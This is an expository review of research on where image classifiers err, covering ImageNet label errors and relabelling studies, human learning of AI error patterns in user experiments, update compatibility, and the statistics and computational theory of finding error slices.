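Reordering the rows and columns of a large confusion matrix can make patterns in the errors visible. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) placed similar classes next to each other in the ImageNet confusion matrices of several networks. More than 98% of the errors then fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. But two blocks that cover all the classes always take up at least half of the matrix, so this finding rules out at most half of the possible confusions. Smaller blocks within these two, such as the one for dogs, narrow down further which classes the networks confuse.

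ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English nouns arranged in a tree, and the tree matches these blocks fairly well. A person can start with a few broad groups and examine the classes within only those that have many errors. Groups can also reveal conditions under which a model fails, such as food in black and white, which anyone can recognise in a new photograph. When Alsallakh and colleagues removed the colour from the validation images, one network's precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles.

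The groups are also useful in training. Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early network, with extra branches that predicted each image's group, and removed the branches after training. The error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%.

Collapsing a group of classes hides the errors inside it, because an image counts as correct if its true and predicted classes are both in the group. A network that recognises dogs but mixes up the breeds, as AlexNet often did, looks nearly perfect at the level of "dog". Summing errors over a whole class also hides information. Alsallakh and colleagues found that one network relied heavily on redness to recognise strawberries and often misclassified unripe ones, a pattern that a row labelled "strawberry" would not reveal.

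A tree can also separate classes that look alike. Görtler and colleagues examined the WordNet group "shore", which contains "lakeside" and "seaside", and found that the network sometimes confused the two. The network also confused both with "sandbar" and "promontory", which belong to another branch, so someone who looked only inside "shore" would have missed those errors.

Alsallakh and colleagues found errors far outside any block especially useful, because many came from faults in the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for "missile" and "projectile, missile", and for "mushroom" and "bolete", which is a kind of mushroom. They estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes. They also found individual wrong labels, such as a lion labelled as a monkey, by looking for images where the network gave its own answer a very high probability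 and the official label a very low one. This method relies on the network's probabilities, and whether those are accurate with many classes is a separate question.

### Expert reviews of ImageNet mistakes

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and then asked people whether that class was present. Each picture is therefore labeled with the class used to find it, even if something else in it is more prominent. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed raters up to eight candidate labels at a time and let them accept several. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left another 3,163 images with none.

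The old labels followed patterns that models could learn. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that part of the recent progress on ImageNet came from exploiting the quirks of its labelling.

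By 2022 the best models made few enough mistakes for people to examine them one by one. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) tested a large network, ViT-3B, on the roughly 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed several acceptable labels. The network appeared to be wrong on 676 of them. Five reviewers examined these cases, discussed any disagreement and voted. They judged that in 298 cases the network's answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. In one case, the network answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

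That left 378 mistakes. The reviewers called about 41% of them major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong, as when the network called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. They also sorted the mistakes into four types, which Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, later tried to reproduce with a program:

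| Type of mistake | Example | Reviewers' count | Program chose the same type | Program found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Object missing from the class list | A chinchilla called a hamster | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Misleading surroundings | A desk and monitor, but no computer, called a desktop computer | 52 | 7 | 23 |
| Unusual example of its class | A stove called a hamper | 30 | 12 | 0 |

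Most confusions between two particular classes occurred only once or twice. The most frequent, such as American chameleon with green lizard, occurred five times each, so fixing a few classes would remove few of the errors. A list of one model's errors would also be a poor guide to another's. Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, was right on 209 of the 378 images but appeared to be wrong on 170 that ViT-3B got right.

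Earlier researchers had tested people on 1,000 of the images. The best person tested scored 97.4% overall, below both ViT-3B (97.8%) and Greedy Soups (98.6%). That person was slightly ahead of the models on objects but scored only 95.4% on animals and other organisms. So for organisms, people often lack the knowledge of the task that Chen and colleagues found they need to spot an error from an explanation.

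The reviewers looked only at images where a model disagreed with the accepted labels, so they could reclassify apparent errors as correct but could not discover cases where a model had repeated a wrong label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that none of them is an expert on dogs or other animals.

Peychev and colleagues' program checks possible explanations for each error, starting with the mildest. It first accepts answers that match an equivalent or broader class, or another object in the picture. It then checks whether the true and predicted classes share one of 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse. The remaining tests look for similar objects missing from the class list, unusual examples, and classes that often appear together. Any error still unexplained counts as a severe failure.

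Peychev and colleagues ran their error-sorting program on 962 models. The more accurate a model was, the smaller the share of its errors that counted as severe, for both organisms and artefacts. If this is right, accuracy understates progress, but the result depends on how well the program sorts errors. When the program explained one of ViT-3B's mistakes, it agreed with the reviewers 73% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement concerns mistakes between similar classes. Of the other 136 mistakes, the program put only 39 into the reviewers' category, and for unusual examples it used the reviewers' own list. Peychev and colleagues re-examined 85 disagreements and found the reviewers' choice clearly better in only 32, though they were judging their own program. The trend for similar classes is convincing, but the counts of errors attributed to misleading surroundings are much less reliable.

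### Errors when several labels are right

ImageNet breaks the assumption of one true class per input in more than one way. Pictures contain several objects, and the classes themselves overlap: every African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which is another ImageNet class. One solution is to give each input u a set L(u) of acceptable classes and to count an error only if the model's answer is outside the set. The signed margin then becomes

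$$\max_{t \in L(u)} s_t(u) - \max_{i \notin L(u)} s_i(u).$$

With this definition, part of a decision boundary can have correct answers on both sides. If a picture shows a desk and a monitor, a small change to the picture that switches the classifier's answer from one to the other causes no error. Someone looking for errors can ignore these parts of the boundary.

Deciding what belongs in L(u) is harder. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images. The annotators first marked every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to marking only objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to settle whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Each decision changes which answers count as errors, even though the model stays the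 same. Under the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images have more than one correct label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

An image with no correct class has an empty L(u), so every answer to it is wrong under the definition. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, count every answer to such an image as right. They used an earlier version of the new labels that covers 625 classes and 31,250 images. Of these images, 4.3% show no listed class. EVA-02, a strong network, scores 90.0% by their rule. It would score about 89.6% if these images were left out and 85.7% if every answer to them were counted as wrong.

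Kisel and colleagues report how often each model is right by the old labels, by the new ones and by both, which is enough to work out how much the errors overlap:

| Model | Wrong by old labels | Wrong by new labels | Wrong by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 15.9% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 17.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.3% | 23.3% | 20.5% |

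EVA-02's error rate hardly changes under the new labels, but more than half of its errors are now images that it got right under the original labels. The 2022 review could not find these cases. Someone who had learned EVA-02's error region from the original labels would have learned the wrong region, and could not have detected this from the model's accuracy.

EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's original labels and seems to have learned their errors. On images where a single new label contradicts the old one, it is right 27% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and can classify without being trained specifically on ImageNet. When scored against the new labels, these models improved the most, by up to 10.8 percentage points, and the gap between the best of them and the specialised networks almost halved.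 Over all 1,000 classes, Volkov and colleagues found gains of 5–6% for multimodal language models and at most 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet.

The new labels may have their own bias, because the annotators saw suggestions from other models while they worked. When annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted or added its answer about half the time. The 625 classes also leave out most of the wildlife that is hardest to tell apart.

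### Language models as classifiers

An ordinary network scores each class on a fixed list. A multimodal language model answers in words, so a researcher has to turn its answer into a class. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways to do this. They asked for a free description and matched it to the nearest class name, or they put all 1,000 names in the prompt and asked for one of them. Models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. Qwen3-VL scored 71.4% by the new labels when the researchers counted such answers as wrong, and 74.4% when they matched them to the nearest listed name. It scored 76.7% with free description. GPT-4o did better with the list (82.4%) than with free description (77.6%).

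Earlier studies often gave the model only a few options, which raises scores. Accuracy falls by 10 to 15 points if the wrong options are classes that another network tends to confuse with the right one. It also depends on how many images the model receives at once and in what order. The decision regions of such a model therefore depend on the prompt, the list of options and sometimes the neighbouring images, as well as the image itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the problem of what to count as the input arises for any model that classifies through a prompt.

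### Test sets of hard images

Researchers also look for weaknesses by collecting images that models get wrong, but a faulty label can be one reason why every model may seem to fail on an image. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that models score lower on ImageNetV2, a newer test set, than on the original partly because some images have several valid labels and only one counts. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels.

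ImageNet-Hard contains images that every model in a group misclassified, no matter how the researchers zoomed or cropped them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 of these images to the ImageNet validation set. Beyer and colleagues' raters had rejected every proposed class for 39% of them, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. ImageNet-Hard still accepts only the original label for 93% of the traced images. ImageNet-A, another set of images that a network misclassified, showed no such excess of wrong labels. Its makers had restricted it to single-object pictures from 200 classes with little overlap.

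## When people can learn where a classifier errs

The experts who reviewed ImageNet mistakes worked from lists of errors and could discuss each image. Someone who uses a classifier at work usually sees one answer at a time and has to decide whether to accept it based on the classifier's past successes and failures. Bansal and colleagues call this person's beliefs about where the classifier errs a *mental model*. Their experiments tested which error regions people can learn from experience alone.

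### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Their example is a classifier that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that a doctor can decide who needs a costly outpatient programme. Suppose it errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", the error region is

$$(\text{age} = \text{old} \wedge \text{pressure} = \text{high}) \vee (\text{age} = \text{young} \wedge \text{pressure} = \text{low}).$$

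A single condition, such as "age = old", is a *literal*, and several literals joined by "and" form a *conjunction*. This rule has two conjunctions of two literals each. *Parsimony* refers to how short a rule can be and still describe where the errors are. If the classifier erred only for young patients with low blood pressure, one conjunction would be enough to describe the error region, so the region would be more parsimonious.

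*Stochasticity* is the degree to which errors and correct answers are mixed among inputs that look alike under a given description. It is measured by the error rate among inputs that fit the description and the error rate among those that don't. If these rates are 100% and 0%, the error region is non-stochastic. If the classifier errs for only 90% of young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor who overrules it for all of them will reject a correct answer in one case out of ten.

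Some of this mixing comes from chance in the outcomes. It also arises when the person sees different features from those the model uses. Suppose the classifier errs on exactly those young patients with low blood pressure who have a certain test result, and the doctor has not seen the test. If 90% of young patients with low blood pressure have that result, the errors follow an exact rule in the model's features but look partly random to the doctor. The mismatch is extreme for images, because people do not perceive the brightness values of individual pixels.

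Making a rule more parsimonious can also make it more stochastic. Shortening "young patients with low blood pressure" to "young patients" makes the rule easier to remember, but it now includes young patients whom the classifier gets right.

The third property is the task's *dimensionality*, counted in features as before. Every added feature gives a person more possible rules to consider.

### A game with a known rule

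Bansal and colleagues tested all three properties in an online game. Objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin advises the player whether each one is defective. The player either accepts the advice or presses a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

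$$4p - 16(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8.$$

The true classes were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred. The researchers had set a rule for these errors, such as "red and square". Twenty-five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played each version of the game and earned about $20 an hour on average.

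Workers generally came closer to the best possible play over the rounds. They earned more when one conjunction described the errors than when two did ("red and square, or small and circle"), and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. But adding literals to a single conjunction, which narrows the pattern without adding another to discover, raised their earnings. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. The longer conjunction is less parsimonious by their definition, so a rule's length is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to learn.

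They then made the errors less regular. The payoffs and error rates together give the average result of accepting Marvin's advice in each version:

| Error rate if the rule fits | Error rate if it doesn't | Average result of accepting if the rule fits | Average result of accepting if it doesn't | Workers choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
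| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100%, with more lapses |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

When errors occurred on both sides of the rule, workers hardly improved. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find such error regions hard to learn. But some workers may have understood the pattern and decided that using it was not worth the risk. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would gain only one cent on average by accepting advice outside it, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents.

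Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers from the published results, to filter out people who were not trying. That quarter could also have included people who tried hard but failed to learn the rule, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

One worker's record shows how learning can go wrong even in an easy version. Marvin erred only on small circles, and the worker could see three features of each object. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice about small blue ones. Several losses later, the worker was overriding Marvin on the blue ones too, but then made a mistake on another red one. The worker began to treat small circles of every colour alike only after that mistake. Most of the wrong decisions came before about round 45, and the worker played almost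 perfectly from then on.

The rule "small red circles" was too narrow, or *over-fitted*. A worker who distrusted Marvin on every small object would have had an *over-generalised* rule. In this game, each error that a narrow rule misses costs the worker 16 cents, while a worker with a broad rule forgoes 4 cents each time they override a correct answer.

### From the game to real classifiers

This setting makes learning easier because the features have names, there are only a few of them, and errors are frequent enough for people to notice a pattern. But the 2022 review of ViT-3B found that even the most frequent confusions between two ImageNet classes occurred only five times each in roughly 20,000 images. Someone who checked every answer would see each of those confusions about once in 4,000 images, and would have to check tens of thousands of images to see the handful of mistakes that taught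 one worker about small circles. If a single rule covers many confusions, people would see examples of it more often.

The compute button is also unrealistic, because in most jobs a person who overrules a classifier has to rely on their own judgement. Knowing where the classifier errs then helps only if the person's judgement is better than the classifier's in those cases.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who had to judge for themselves. Their participants were 58 players of Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. The players first worked alone. A simulated assistant then advised them on 40 videos, with the right answer shown after each, and on 40 more without this feedback. Half the vessels in each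 set were stalled.

The assistant was right 75% of the time in every version, but the kind of error varied. Its error rate for each answer follows from the counts that the researchers fixed in advance:

| Version of the assistant | Stalls missed, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 20 | Error rate when it says "flowing" | Error rate when it says "stalled" | Players' accuracy alone | Players' accuracy with advice |
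|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 66% | 72% |
| Misses stalls | 9 | 1 | 32% | 8% | 66% | 72% |
| Raises false alarms | 1 | 9 | 8% | 32% | 68% | 77% |

After all 80 videos, 72% of the players denied or doubted that they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. When asked to choose, 33 of the 52 who answered said that it erred equally often on flowing and stalled vessels. They included 12 of 19 players with the balanced assistant, 11 of 17 with the one that missed stalls, and 10 of 16 with the one that raised false alarms. These shares are almost identical, so what the players had seen seems to have had little effect on their answers. Of the 33 players with an unbalanced assistant, only 9 named its more common kind of error.

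The assistant's errors followed a very short rule, such as "be careful when it says 'flowing'". But it erred 32% of the time when the rule applied and 8% when it didn't, a much weaker contrast than the 85% and 15% that workers in the assembly-line game had failed to learn. The rule's simplicity was evidently not enough to make up for so much randomness in the errors, at least within 40 videos with feedback.

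Players benefited from the advice anyway. Those of middling skill improved most with the assistant that raised false alarms, from 70% to 80%, better than the assistant's own 75%. This group had only eight players, but Inkpen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Working alone, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they could often see that an alarm was false. They corrected the assistant because they knew the task, though they understood little about its errors.

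Feedback also affected participants' opinion of the assistant. After the 40 videos with feedback, they rated its performance at 2.45 out of 5 on average. After 40 more without feedback, the average rose to 3.32, although the assistant's accuracy had not changed. People who seldom learn the right answer may therefore overrate a classifier because they don't see its errors.

Few studies have yet compared different error patterns (*Navigating AI Errors*, 2026). Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did so in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool, with one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and a successful diagram earned them 50 cents.

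The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw failures on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw them on complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. Their result is about how much people use a tool, not whether they learned the pattern of failures. Someone who had learned it perfectly could bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones and still have an ordinary average.

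### When the classifier changes

Once someone has learned where a classifier errs, an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that an update that makes a classifier more accurate can make the person and the classifier perform worse together.

The payoffs of the assembly-line game show how this happens. Suppose Marvin errs on small circles, which make up 10 of every 100 objects. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 90 answers and earns 360 cents. An update then fixes the small circles but introduces errors on 5 large squares, so Marvin's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If the worker still follows the old rule, they gain nothing from the small circles, earn 340 cents from 85 correct answers and lose 80 cents on the squares, for a total of 260 cents. After learning the new rule, the worker would earn 380 cents,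 but learning it also costs money.

To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues compute an update's *backward compatibility*, the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. If the update had instead fixed half the small circles and changed nothing else, compatibility would be 100%, accuracy would again be 95%, and the worker could keep the old habits and still earn 360 cents. Developers can encourage such updates by penalizing errors during training on inputs that the old version got right. This may lower accuracy, because the penalty also discourages changes that fix more errors than they introduce.

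### Teaching with chosen examples

If learning from experience is slow, a developer who has already tested the classifier could teach users where it errs. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to do this with a few well-chosen examples. They assume that people generalise from examples by similarity. A person remembers a lesson from each example $z_i$, "rely on the AI here" or "answer this yourself", and applies it to a new input z if

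$$K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i,$$

where K measures similarity and $\gamma_i$ sets how far the lesson extends. If several lessons apply, the more similar examples count for more. If none applies, the person falls back on old habits.

A program then picks examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together. Let L(D) be the loss after teaching the set of examples D, with ∅ for no teaching, $D_m$ for the program's choice and $D^*$ for the best possible set of the same size. Mozannar and colleagues prove that

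$$L(\varnothing) - L(D_m) \geq \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\left(L(\varnothing) - L(D^*)\right).$$

The program's choice therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. The proof assumes that the same decision is right throughout the area each lesson covers, and that the person learns exactly how far each lesson extends. Mozannar and colleagues also simulated a user working with a real CIFAR-10 network. This user learned each lesson's exact extent, but a lesson's area could include images where the opposite decision was right, so the guarantee did not apply. Four examples still raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with 97.9% for choosing perfectly between user and network on every image.

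Real people did much worse. Their task was to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, either by themselves or by handing the question to an AI. Mozannar and colleagues first looked for errors in a leading question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it failed. They instead built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. A correct lesson had the form "the AI is good at music" or "the AI is bad at soccer", so the errors were as simple and as free of randomness as an experimenter could make them.

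Fifty workers each studied nine examples from nine topics. For every example, they answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson. Only 25 wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules about the type of question, or rules that were too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" for a topic that covered only musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. A second group of 50 saw examples with highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, and only 14 of them wrote the right lessons.

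In the test that followed, workers answered 15 questions without feedback and without seeing the AI's answers. The score, out of 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Those who had written the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. More careful workers may have been better at both writing lessons and answering questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the lessons caused it. The whole group scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 of a third group, who had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

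Workers who had learned the right lessons did not always use them. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI, although it answered perfectly on its good topics and the workers' notes stayed on the screen. The AI scored 46.7 over all test questions, so these workers chose when to rely on it only slightly better than chance. They may have misjudged which topic a question belonged to, or handed questions to the AI because that was less work than selecting an answer.

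### Teaching with rules in plain language

Since half the workers could not put the lessons into words, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives participants written descriptions. A program looks for groups of similar inputs where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. In each lesson, participants try one example from a group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the accuracy of people and AI in that group, and more examples. Participants repeat the lessons they got wrong.

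This time the AI was real, a detector that looks for traffic lights in photographs taken from cars. The researchers blurred the photographs to make them hard for people. Each arm of the study had 50 participants, who judged 20 images per condition:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the detector, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Lessons with descriptions | 82.6% |
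| Simpler lessons without descriptions, using another program's groups | 80.4% |
| No lessons, but recommendations shown with each image | 81.4% |
| Lessons with descriptions, plus recommendations | 79.9% |

Only the lessons with descriptions produced a result significantly different from the 77.2% without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take the weaker result of the simpler lessons as a sign that the content of the rules mattered, not just practice. The evidence for this is thin, because the results of the two kinds of lesson differ by 2.2 points and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4. Lessons probably help in this task, but we cannot tell from this study how much of the benefit comes from the descriptions.

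Some of the information that all participants received was also hard to use. A summary card listed the detector's accuracy as 86% on images without traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. Someone trying to tell whether a blurred image contains a traffic light cannot know which figure applies. This is another mismatch of features, because the developers described the errors in terms of the correct answers, which users don't have.

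In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects with help from GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. They scored 52.8% alone, 75.0% with the model, and 74.4% with both the model and lessons. People shown recommendations without lessons scored 69.8%, although chance could explain this drop. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that lessons added little because the model was so much better than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty.

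Chandrasekaran and colleagues used seven hand-picked examples to teach people about a system that answers questions about pictures, and people became better at detecting its failures. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people written descriptions of an AI's behaviour, but both the AI and the descriptions were artificial, so the researchers did not have to find errors in a real model that could be described in words.

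The traffic-light results suggest that finding good rules may now be a bigger obstacle than teaching them. Separately, Mozannar and colleagues simulated a user who followed ten such rules exactly and otherwise decided at random whether to rely on the detector. The simulated user erred on 17.8% of new images, compared with 17.4% for people who had taken the lessons. The image samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but remembering these rules perfectly would probably not have helped people much.

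## Whether a short description of the errors exists and can be found

Mozannar and colleagues used a program to find the groups of traffic-light images that their lessons described. Three objections to such a search each contain some truth, but together they do not show that it is hopeless for most classifiers. The first is that with many features, there are too many possible rules to test against the data. The second is that even with enough data, no program could search through all of them. The third is that developers repair the errors that someone can describe, so the remaining errors have no short description.

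### Counting the rules

A *slice* is a group of inputs with something in common, such as night photographs, for which a developer measures accuracy separately. If every feature has two possible values, a simple kind of slice is a conjunction of two literals, like "old patients with high blood pressure". Choosing two of n features and a value for each gives

$$4 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = 2n(n-1)$$

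rules. That is 12 rules for 3 features and 1,998,000 for 1,000 features.

Most possible error regions match none of these rules. Three features allow 8 different inputs and so 2⁸ = 256 possible error regions, of which only 12 are two-literal conjunctions. With 20 features there are about a million different inputs, and the number of possible error regions has more than 300,000 digits, but there are only 760 two-literal conjunctions. However, classifiers don't err on random sets of inputs. One ImageNet network, for example, failed on food in black and white. Whether a short rule fits a particular classifier therefore has to be tested on data.

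A natural worry is that among two million rules, some will fit the errors in any data set by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. If a slice has true error rate p, and m random examples from it have error rate p̂, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \geq t\big) \leq 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With N rules, the chance that at least one estimate is off by t or more is at most N times as large. To keep that chance below δ, each slice needs

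$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

examples. N appears only inside the logarithm, so the requirement grows slowly. For estimates within 5 percentage points, all at once and with 95% confidence, it works out as follows:

| Rules under test | Number of rules | Examples needed in each slice |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 738 |
| Two literals, 3 features | 12 | 1,235 |
| Two literals, 1,000 features | 1,998,000 | 3,640 |
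| Three literals, 1,000 features | 1.3 billion | 4,940 |
| Any number of literals, 1,000 features | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 220,460 |

The calculation assumes that someone lists the rules before looking at the errors. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that every imperfect classifier fails completely on one "group", the inputs it got wrong. A rule that lists those inputs fits the old data perfectly but is useless for new inputs.

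### Small slices

The number of rules matters much less than the size of the slices. If a slice holds 1% of the data, collecting 3,640 examples of it takes about 364,000 examples. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would include only about 500 from such a slice, which is enough to guarantee estimates for two million rules at once only to within 13.5 points.

Longer rules usually describe smaller slices. If the features are independent and evenly split, a two-literal conjunction covers a quarter of all inputs, so about 14,600 examples are enough. A seven-literal conjunction covers 1/128 of all inputs. Testing all seven-literal rules on 1,000 features takes 9,670 examples per slice, less than three times as many as for two literals, but about 1.2 million in total because each slice is so small.

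Having many classes has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests each two-literal rule separately for each of 1,000 equally common predicted classes. Testing a thousand times as many rules raises the number of examples needed per slice only from 3,640 to 5,021. But each slice contains a thousandth as much of the data, so the total needed rises from about 14,600 to about 20 million.

Large differences are easier to find. Estimating error rates to within 15 points takes only 405 examples per slice, or 40,500 in all if each slice is 1% of the inputs. If a classifier errs on 10% of inputs overall and on 40% of a slice, the slice's measured error rate would still be at least 25%. A data set the size of ImageNet's validation set is therefore large enough to reveal a severe weakness in 1% of the inputs, but not a mild one.

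### Searching through the rules

A computer can check two million rules one by one, and probably the 1.3 billion with three literals. There are 663 billion with four literals, and no computer can check all 10⁴⁷⁷ conjunctions of any length. Kearns and colleagues observe that computation is a large obstacle in a case like this, while the amount of data is not.

Building a rule one condition at a time can fail. One example is the hospital classifier that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. If the four combinations of age and pressure are equally common, the error rate is 50% among older patients, younger patients, those with high pressure and those with low, so the pattern can't be seen from any single condition. Kearns and colleagues give a similar example of discrimination, in which a classifier accepts only black men and white women.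 It accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

Kearns and colleagues call the search for a badly treated group *auditing*. An auditor receives examples with a yes-or-no outcome and a family of permitted groups, such as all conjunctions. For a group g, let α be its share of the inputs and β the difference between the rate of "yes" in the group and the overall rate. The auditor must find a group where αβ is large, if one exists. Their outcomes were acceptance and false positives, but the argument works for any yes-or-no outcome, including "the classifier erred".

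Multiplying by α gives small groups little weight, which is intended because their rates are hard to estimate. If a classifier errs on 10% of inputs, a group containing 1% of inputs, all misclassified, has αβ = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. An auditor that looks only for values above 0.01 would miss this group.

In *weak agnostic learning*, a basic problem in the theory of machine learning, a program receives labelled examples and a family of rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels better than a coin toss by a given amount, the program must find one that also does better than a coin toss, though perhaps by less. The problem is called "weak" because the rule found only has to do somewhat better than a coin toss, and "agnostic" because no rule in the family has to be exactly right.

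Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing and weak agnostic learning are computationally equivalent, so an efficient program for one yields an efficient program for the other. The simplest case is a sample with equally many errors and correct answers. Take a group with more errors than average, and predict "error" inside it and "correct" outside. The share of right predictions is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\beta.$$

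For example, suppose a slice holds 20% of the sample and 70% of its answers are errors, so αβ = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other 80% must then have an error rate of 45% to bring the average to 50%. Predicting an error inside the slice and a correct answer outside it is right for 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 58% of the sample, which matches the formula. A group with a large αβ therefore gives a rule that predicts errors better than a coin flip, and vice versa.

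The equivalence means that auditing is hard in theory, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple families of rules. Under standard assumptions about computation, no program can audit efficiently for all conjunctions, or for all *halfspaces* (sets of inputs on one side of a flat surface), on every distribution of data. But the result for conjunctions allows them to be of any length. If a person can remember only two or three conditions, the rules need be no longer than that, and a program can try every combination. The theorem therefore does not rule out finding short rules, provided that someone has already named the features. For images, naming the features is a separate problem, which slice discovery algorithms try to solve.

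### Heuristics and their guarantees

Kearns and colleagues are also hopeful about auditing in practice. Programmers routinely train accurate classifiers with methods that could fail badly in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each data set separately, so an ordinary learning method that can predict the outcomes in a data set can also audit it. They used linear regression to search a data set about communities and crime for groups that were treated unfairly, defined by 18 attributes, and then trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across the groups.

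*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) objects that such heuristics come with no guarantee. This matters mainly when a search finds nothing, because there may be no bad slice or the method may have missed one. If the search does propose a slice, a developer can check it on fresh data, however it was found.

One way to get a guarantee is to assume something about the data, such as that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Efficient learning programs exist for some halfspaces under this assumption, but the 2018 proof does not carry over to this setting. It concerns rules only slightly better than chance, and the usual way to strengthen such rules gives some examples more weight, so the data may no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues avoid reweighting by searching among groups of one fixed size at a time. For groups of the same size, the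 difference in rates depends directly on how well the group predicts the outcome, so the group that predicts it best is also the worst treated.

This method gives an efficient audit for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed precision, but grows steeply as the precision increases. Each of these halfspaces contains exactly half the inputs, which is much too broad to isolate a rare kind of error.

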